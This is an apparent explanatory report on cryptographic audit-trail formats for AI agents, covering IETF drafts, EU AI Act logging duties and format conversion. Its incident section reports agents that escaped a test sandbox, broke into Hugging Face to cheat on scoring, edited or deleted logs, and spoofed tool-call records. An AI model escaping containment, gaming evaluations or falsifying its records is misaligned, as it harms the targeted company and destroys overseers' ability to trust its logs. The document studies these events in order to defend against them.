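The SCITT framework itself is finished. RFC 9943, published in June 2026, defines the architecture, and RFC 9942 defines COSE Receipts, the format for confirming that a log contains an entry. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration rules, adds it to a log and returns a receipt. Anyone can then verify the issuer's signature and the log's receipt with general-purpose software.

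Because these standards apply to any kind of statement, a general verifier can establish that a payment company signed certain bytes and that a log accepted them, but not whether the bytes describe an approved transfer. The agent proposals are meant to fill that gap, but even those designed for SCITT do not yet fully conform to it. Emirdag's April version uses its own hash chain for receipts and defers the switch to the COSE Receipts format until a later revision. Toraman acknowledges that the reference implementation does not yet produce all the header fields registration requires. Sello's header, as Figuera describes it, also lacks the issuer and subject fields SCITT prescribes.

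Even the same signature scheme can have two labels. Sello uses an older COSE identifier for Ed25519, while Toraman uses a newer one that specifies the scheme more precisely. The mathematics is identical, but a library that supports only the older identifier will reject Toraman's receipts.

The number of proposals has grown quickly. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the working group's public page, lists its official documents and, separately, related drafts that anyone may submit. The IETF page had almost twice as many related documents in early July as in mid-June, and by late November the IETF page had 39:

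| Date in 2026 | Related documents | Documents with agents in the title |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | 8 | 2 |
| Early July | 14 | 5 |
| Late November | 39 | 15 |

One of the fifteen is a notice that its author has stopped work on a payment format. Even so, the count is too low for agent logging as a whole, because it omits drafts that concern agents but don't name them in the title, such as one on recording permission before an AI acts, and drafts outside SCITT, such as Sharif's and Farley's.

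None of the agent drafts on the page is an official working group document. An individual draft has no IETF endorsement, even if its author lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, as Sharif and Toraman do. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is also an individual draft, and Kühlewind's job at Ericsson does not change its status. It covers the architecture and leaves the record format to others.

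Drafts also expire after six months unless the author submits a new version. Emirdag replaced the April version three days before it would have expired. The May version of AGTP-LOG, the IETF draft in which the platform signs the log, was valid until November 27, and the current version of xkumakichi's format is valid until December 21. Expiry does not invalidate existing records, but an operator should archive the exact version it used, because a verifier may need it years later.

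A new version of a format can also invalidate old records. In March, Sharif's format had eleven mandatory fields. The August version added a twelfth, record_phase, which indicates whether the recorder wrote the record before, during or after the action. A strict verifier for the new version rejects every record from before the change. The operator cannot simply add the missing field, because that would change each record's hash. The records also contain no version number, so a verifier cannot determine which version's rules to apply.

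Sharif's own example would fail a strict check, because its session identifier begins with "sess" and the format requires a standard random identifier made of hexadecimal digits. The slip is minor, but it suggests that nobody had run the published example through a complete verifier. Toraman tightened the rules in August. Old receipts keep their hashes and signatures, but the new version rejects some of them, such as those with an unknown field or an empty identifier.

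### TRACE, OpenTelemetry and the formal standards

One competing effort outside the IETF is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification for agent records backed by hardware attestation. The vendor OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). In August the Linux Foundation announced that it would provide neutral governance so that no single vendor controls the specification, though this does not make TRACE a formal standard.

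TRACE combines existing IETF work: a format for claims signed by hardware, a set of roles for those who produce and check the claims, and SCITT for the log. Its records link an agent's software, policies and tools to the hardware environment in which they ran, a link that Sharif's and Farley's formats mostly leave unspecified. Infosecurity Magazine reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the reference library in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so this number is a poor measure of how many organizations use it.

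OpenTelemetry, a common system for monitoring software, has conventions for naming an agent's model calls, tool calls and token counts. The project classifies its conventions for generative AI as still in development, and in 2025 it replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". A monitoring dashboard needs only a small update to handle the new name, but if a tool renames the field in records that an operator has already hashed, the hashes of those records no longer match. The recorder should therefore keep the bytes it hashed and let monitoring tools work on a copy.

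OpenTelemetry's conventions do not prescribe a hash chain or signature, so OpenTelemetry complements an audit trail but does not replace it. Emirdag's format has an optional field for an OpenTelemetry trace identifier, which lets an investigator move from a signed record to the detailed monitoring data for the same action.

Two formal standards, both still drafts in 2025, deal directly with logging. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems, and the European prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The European standard may matter more to companies than any of the IETF proposals because of the AI Act. Under the Act, a system that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has listed that standard in its Official Journal. Sharif claims support for both standards but wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard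 for life cycle processes, so the claim is a poor basis for choosing a format.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that decides who gets a loan is normally covered. A coding agent usually isn't, and neither is an agent that only carries out payments. Three articles matter most:

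| Article | Who has to act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider that develops the system | Build it so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer that uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |

Article 12 requires logging of the events needed to identify risks and major changes to the system, track its performance on the market and monitor its use. The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The minimum therefore doesn't permit a company to keep personal data in its logs indefinitely.

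None of these articles mentions hashes, signatures, Merkle trees or an outside log. Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-resistant, although Emirdag summarizes it as "tamper-resistant logging". An ordinary database that records the right events could satisfy Article 12. Cryptography may still help a company convince a regulator that its logs are genuine.

The legal tables in the technical drafts need checking against the law. Sharif attributes the six-month minimum for keeping logs to Article 12 of the EU AI Act, but it is in Articles 19 and 26. Sharif also writes that the logs must conform to recognized standards. The European Commission proposed such a rule in 2021, but it is not in Article 12 of the final act. Another of Sharif's tables treats four items as general requirements, although the act requires them only for remote biometric identification. One of them is the reference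 database against which such a system checks a face, but Sharif matches it to the agent's identifier and version, which are unrelated.

*Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) maps receipt fields to Articles 12 and 26 and to the EU's rules on digital incidents in finance. The mapping can help a company find gaps in its records, but the document is an individual draft, and following it does not prove compliance with any of these laws.

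The duties also start later than the drafts suggest. Sharif's August version still gives August 2, 2026, as the date for high-risk systems. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. A main reason was that the supporting standards were late. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish a common format before most companies need one, and it removes the strongest reason to rush to adopt an unfinished draft.

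### Longer retention in finance

Financial companies often have to keep records for much longer than six months. In the United States, SEC Rule 17a-4 requires securities brokers to keep some records for six years and others for three. A broker must store electronic records so that nobody can overwrite them, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. EU rules require investment firms to keep data on orders and transactions for five years, in a form that nobody can manipulate. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires twelve months of logs and a mechanism that detects changes to them.

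These rules come closer to requiring an audit trail than the AI Act does, but they don't prescribe a method either. Write-once storage can satisfy the SEC's rule without hashing. The rules also don't cover every event. A broker has to keep a record of an order that an agent placed, but not necessarily of every web page the agent read beforehand.

Storage is a minor obstacle to keeping records this long. For the fleet that makes 500,000 tool calls a day, 512-byte records take up 47 GB over six months and 560 GB over six years. Text payloads for six years add about 2.4 TB. Keeping the records checkable is harder. The validation rules in Sharif's and Toraman's formats each changed within five months, and over six years an operator might write records under a dozen versions. For each version, the operator has to keep the specification, a working verifier and the public keys.

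Emirdag's format has a label for the retention period, and recommends "regulatory_7yr" for trades under US rules that require no more than six years' retention. The label only describes the record, so software still has to enforce the deadline and someone has to check that the deadline is correct.

### What converters preserve and what they break

A converter can translate the agent's name, the time, the tool and the payload hashes between most formats. This is enough to search the logs of several companies or to count how often an agent called a tool. Some meanings get lost along the way, because the formats have different lists of possible results:

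| Event | Sharif | Figuera | Emirdag, April version | Farley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded | success | success | completed | allow |
| The action ran out of time | timeout | error | failed | allow |
| A policy blocked the action | denied | denied | No matching value | deny |
| A person still has to approve | escalated | No matching value | pending_confirmation | require_approval |

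Farley's "allow" means only that the policy permitted the call, so a converter that turns it into "success" adds information that nobody recorded. If a timeout is converted to "error" in Sello, another converter can't turn it back into a timeout. Emirdag's closest value for a blocked payment is "failed", which would suggest that the agent had tried to make the payment.

Hashes and signatures almost never survive conversion between formats. Sharif's screening record gives the time as 2026-03-29T14:00:00.150Z, which Emirdag's format would store as 1774792800150, the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970. The same moment in British Summer Time, 15:00:00.150+01:00, gives the same number. The number doesn't show which version the recorder hashed, so a converter may restore the wrong one, which breaks the chain.

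Numbers have the same problem. Canonical JSON writes the amounts 500 and 500.00 identically, as 500. In CBOR, the whole number 500 is 19 01 f4, while the decimal number 500.0 can be f9 5f d0, so a converter has to pick one. Canonical JSON also can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion exactly, so a 64-bit transaction identifier may come back with a different last digit unless the converter stores it as text.

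A converter can sign its output with its own key. Unlike the original signature, which showed that the payment company had issued the record, the new one shows only that the converter's operator vouches for the translation. An auditor then has to trust that operator as well, or check the translation against the original.

Keeping the original bytes and adding the translation next to them is safer. The auditor searches the translated records and checks the originals of the few disputed events with the original verifier. If the translations are as large as the originals, the fleet's records grow from 93 to 187 GB a year, which costs about $47 more to load at the CloudWatch price. The operator can also put an original record unchanged inside a COSE envelope and register it in a SCITT log. Toraman's receipts allow this, since the envelope carries a receipt that already has its own signature.

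With fifteen formats, a common target format would reduce the number of converters from 210 (one in each direction for every pair) to fifteen. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), the draft by Birkholz, Heldt and Steele on agent conversation records, proposes a common format for the logs of different vendors' agents. But someone still has to write each converter. Toraman notes that Farley's receipts need an adapter before a SCITT log can accept them, and leaves the mapping of fields to "whoever needs to port one".

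Parties could keep their own record formats and agree on a shared identifier for each action. Farley proposes hashing the agent's identifier, the type of action, the permissions it needs and the time. If two companies compute the same hash, they can match their records without translating them.

The hashes match only if both companies use exactly the same time. If one records the call at 150 milliseconds past the second and the other at 151, the hashes will not match, so the agent should send the time, or a random identifier, with the request. Farley's hash also leaves out the arguments, so it would match even if the two records named different payees. It is useful for finding the two records but not for proving that they agree. Toraman's separate proposal computes one value from an approval and the exact attempt to carry it out, which would link the records more closely.

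### An early common format or more competition

The main argument for agreeing on a format soon is that audit records are unusually hard to change later. A company can convert an ordinary database to a new format, but re-encoded audit records would no longer match the hashes it has already anchored. The longer companies go without a common format, the more records auditors will need special software to check. A company that chooses one vendor's recorder may also find that its insurer or customers can verify only records from another vendor's.

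Certificate Transparency shows how long an early format can last on the web. A second version with improved data structures came out in 2021, but the web's logs still use those of the first. An early format for agents could therefore bring compatibility quickly, but its mistakes could remain for a decade.

Standardizing the formats earlier would have preserved many mistakes. Sharif's March version let an operator conform fully while writing every record after the action, so its logs could not show that a policy check had come first. In July, reviewers of Toraman's receipts found that the phrase "real-world outcome" mixed three claims: that a person had approved the action beforehand, that a machine had reported carrying it out, and that the physical effect had occurred. Toraman also corrected two false sentences about the hash chain, after another draft had adopted that chain for its own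 records. Open review caught these errors within months because few people depended on the drafts yet.

Competing formats duplicate work, and some also come with commercial interests. *Evidence Envelope Specification* (Emirdag, 2026) releases its format under an open license, but the company behind it, VERIDIC, keeps its custody service proprietary. This business model is common and does not make the format worse, but a format that requires an independent custodian also creates demand for companies that sell custody.

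Patents are a more direct risk. The November IETF page lists one patent disclosure for Emirdag's profile, eight for a format called Agent Action Capsules and nine for a protocol that reconciles different records. A disclosure means that someone believes a patent or application may cover the technology, though a court might disagree. A standards body should still settle the licensing terms before adopting any of these formats as the common standard.

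On balance, the IETF should standardize a few parts soon and leave the rest open. COSE and SCITT already provide an envelope and a log receipt. The IETF still needs to add a fixed way to turn tool arguments into bytes before hashing, an identifier that travels with each request, a version number in every record, and public test vectors. Competitors could adopt these without agreeing on who should sign or which fields matter, and together they would let an auditor match two companies' records of the same payment. The fields are still changing too fast to standardize, and the EU's delay means nobody has to settle them in 2026.

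An operator that needs an audit trail now can prepare for however the standards develop by storing the exact bytes it hashed, along with the format version and the verification software. A recorder that can export records in a COSE envelope is also preferable, because general-purpose software can then at least verify the signature.

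## Reports from incidents and early deployments

The most detailed public accounts of an investigation into AI agents' logs are about the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them cheat on the test. The investigators' main difficulties were that the logs were incomplete, other companies had some of them, and nobody could read them all. Tamper-evident logs would not have solved any of these problems, but they would have settled a few questions that remain open. There is little other evidence from practice, because most cryptographic audit trails for agents are new and have few known users.

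### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers about 17,600 actions (17,613 according to the company's online replay of the incident) over 108 hours, from July 9 to July 13. The agents worked from a sandbox on a third party's infrastructure. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it and matched these with its own platform's logs. The count includes only the actions the company could recover, so the agents may have taken more.

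Hugging Face found it impractical to reconstruct the actions by hand. A person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break, as Help Net Security calculates, or about 37 eight-hour working days. Language models did the analysis in hours, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained so many real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. An operator who uses a hosted model to read its audit trail may have requests blocked in the same way, and may send credentials to the model's provider.

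The logs were also hard to search because the agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic. A plain search found only a quarter of the exposed secrets until Hugging Face decoded that traffic, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A hash chain would have preserved the scrambled text without making it easier to read.

The arguments of the agents' calls also mattered. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that every destructive call to the cloud service used a setting that only simulates the action. A log of only the calls' names would have made these simulations look like real attempts at destruction.

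Other parties had much of the missing evidence. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not realize that its own agents were responsible until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). A shared identifier in every request would probably not have helped OpenAI make the connection, because the agents used stolen credentials and routes that OpenAI did not control.

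Some of the evidence was in two public repositories that the agents used to store files, according to *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media. A monitoring service retrieved 510 of the 544 objects in them, but the uploads covered less than nine of the 108 hours.

### What METR could learn from OpenAI's transcripts

In August, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's side of the incident. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorized message board.

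Hugging Face had described an agent whose goal was to steal the test's solutions. From the transcripts, METR found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. METR relied partly on the models' written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues' audit trail format leaves that reasoning out, so it would have offered weaker evidence of the motive.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. A timestamp in every record, as in Sharif's and Figuera's formats, would have made the estimates unnecessary.

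Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, partly because resetting an agent's container, the isolated environment it worked in, erased the latest entries. To estimate the loss, METR picked 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Zhao recommends this kind of comparison between two records, although in this case nobody had planned the message board as a log.

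Reading the transcripts cost far more than storing them. METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, to analyze them with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average was five million tokens of four bytes each, all 1,300 transcripts would take up 26 GB and cost $13 to load at the CloudWatch price. The analysis was also unreliable. The model once overlooked a large amount of data, and the researchers did not notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the researchers.

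An auditor can check signed logs only if it can get them, and METR's access depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which METR already had. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published report. METR says that, apart from redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

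### Where tamper evidence would have helped

At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in falsifying their records, because they believed an automated grader would read the transcripts. Some tried to edit or delete log files inside their containers. METR worked from transcripts stored elsewhere and found no case of an agent changing one afterward. This is good practical evidence for keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach, which requires no cryptography.

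About 7% of the transcripts nevertheless contained false entries. Some agents had interfered with the system that runs tool calls, so the transcript listed one command while another ran. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique but could not rule out subtler uses. Exposing these entries would have required a separate record of the programs that ran, stored where the agents could not alter it.

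Infosecurity Magazine reports that OPAQUE, the vendor that developed TRACE, cites the incident to argue for hardware-backed records. Such records might have shown which restrictions were in force, but they would have exposed the false tool calls only if the protected hardware area included the part of the system that the agents altered.

Anchoring would have helped establish whether anyone changed the records later. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted the message board by July 19, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out, and it has a similar doubt about the transcripts. If OpenAI had anchored a root of both every evening, METR could have recomputed the roots and detected any change made after that. This would have been simple for the transcripts, but the message board was part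 of a software package cache, which hardly any operator would think to anchor.

METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. Roots anchored in July would have let METR check that the transcripts matched what OpenAI had recorded at the time. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why the United States is not charging OpenAI under its computer crime law. In a trial, OpenAI would hold the main evidence as the defendant, and a court might insist on such a check.

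Even unaltered logs support only limited conclusions. According to noze, Hugging Face's network logs ruled out bulk extraction from an internal database. But Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not mean nothing left the environment.

A single incident can't show how common these problems are. The two companies in this one also cooperated, whereas tamper evidence is most useful when the parties distrust each other. Tamper evidence would probably be more valuable in a dispute between a vendor and a customer over a deleted database than this case suggests.

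### Who signs agents' logs today

Figures on adoption are scarce, and most come from people who want their own project to succeed:

| Project | Date | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Asqav | April 2026 | Works with five agent frameworks, no user figures |
| Sello | May 2026 | No service issues receipts |
| halo-record | After July 2026 | Mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out |
| TRACE | August 2026 | Nearly 135,000 library downloads in ten weeks |

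The entry for Sello is the most credible because Figuera had no reason to understate it. TRACE is downloaded about 1,900 times a day. Twenty companies could account for that if each ran 100 automated software builds a day and every build downloaded a fresh copy.

Asqav, a Python library by Gomes Marques, signs each action with ML-DSA-65 and adds a timestamp, according to Help Net Security's *Asqav*. Each signature is 3,309 bytes, so the fleet with 500,000 daily tool calls would produce about 600 GB of signatures a year, more than six times the size of its records. Gomes Marques says the chain of entries breaks if someone tries to omit one, but a break cannot reveal actions the library never recorded.

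Some vendors already ship products that sign agents' actions. Figuera lists Pipelock, which runs a signing program alongside the agent, and Attested Intelligence, whose proxy signs a receipt for every tool call. In both cases, the agent's operator controls the signer. Pipelock lists signing by an independent party as a future plan.

No major AI laboratory appears to have said publicly that it signs or hash-chains its agents' logs, though a laboratory could do so without announcing it.

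AWS CloudTrail, the most mature system in wide use, was not designed for agents. It records calls to Amazon's cloud services and delivers the log files to the customer's storage. Since 2015, customers have been able to turn on signed digests. CloudTrail then delivers a digest file every hour, containing the SHA-256 hash of each log file from that hour and the signature of the previous digest. Amazon signs each digest with a key that the customer does not have, so an intruder in the customer's account could delete the files but could not forge replacements. CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour without activity, so customers can tell a quiet hour from a missing log.

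For an agent that works in Amazon's cloud, these logs already do part of what Sello proposes, because the called service writes and signs them. If a coding agent deletes a cloud database, CloudTrail records the call whether or not the harness does. But it does not record shell commands or file edits on the agent's own machine. By default it also omits many high-volume operations, such as reading individual stored files, and customers pay extra to include them. It cannot distinguish an agent from a developer if both use the same credentials, so operators should give every agent its own.

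### Who pays and who benefits

Vendors that sell agents to other companies have the clearest reason to pay for an audit trail. A customer's security team will ask what the agent did with its data, and a log the customer can check is more convincing than the vendor's description. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Help Net Security that vendors adopt such logs because "it closes deals". He named no deal, and he says his early users are mostly trying the software out. The claim is plausible because even one small contract would cover the cost of loading a year of records for the whole fleet, about $47 by the earlier estimate.

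A vendor can rewrite a chain that it alone holds. To guard against this and fund his work, Kuan plans to run an outside witness service that stores the number of records and the newest hash. If the vendor pays for the service, the witness depends financially on the company it checks, as company auditors do. Customers could reduce this risk by keeping their own copies of both values.

Insurers would benefit because they need to establish what an agent did when a client files a claim, and the client holds the logs. Kuan says that insurers are beginning to ask about this and that AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logging. He names no insurer, and he would profit from both developments. A certificate would mean little if the assessor accepted a hash chain with no outside witness.

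The services that agents call have the least to gain. They would bear the burden of issuing Sello's receipts while the agent's owner gets the evidence, and a receipt could even be used against the service that signed it. Figuera suggests three ways to change this, the first of which is a legal mandate based on the EU AI Act. But the act's logging duties apply only to the providers and deployers of high-risk systems, so lawmakers would have to add a new duty to cover every bank or mail server an agent calls.

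Figuera also expects that services that issue receipts might charge more, if owners value receipts enough to pay for them. The third suggestion, tying receipts to payment, seems more promising. If a payment network refused to pay a service until it issued a receipt, the service would have an immediate reason to issue one, much as certificate issuers log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones. This would work only for services that charge agents through such a network. No one would have a reason to add receipts to a company's internal database or mail server unless the company required them.
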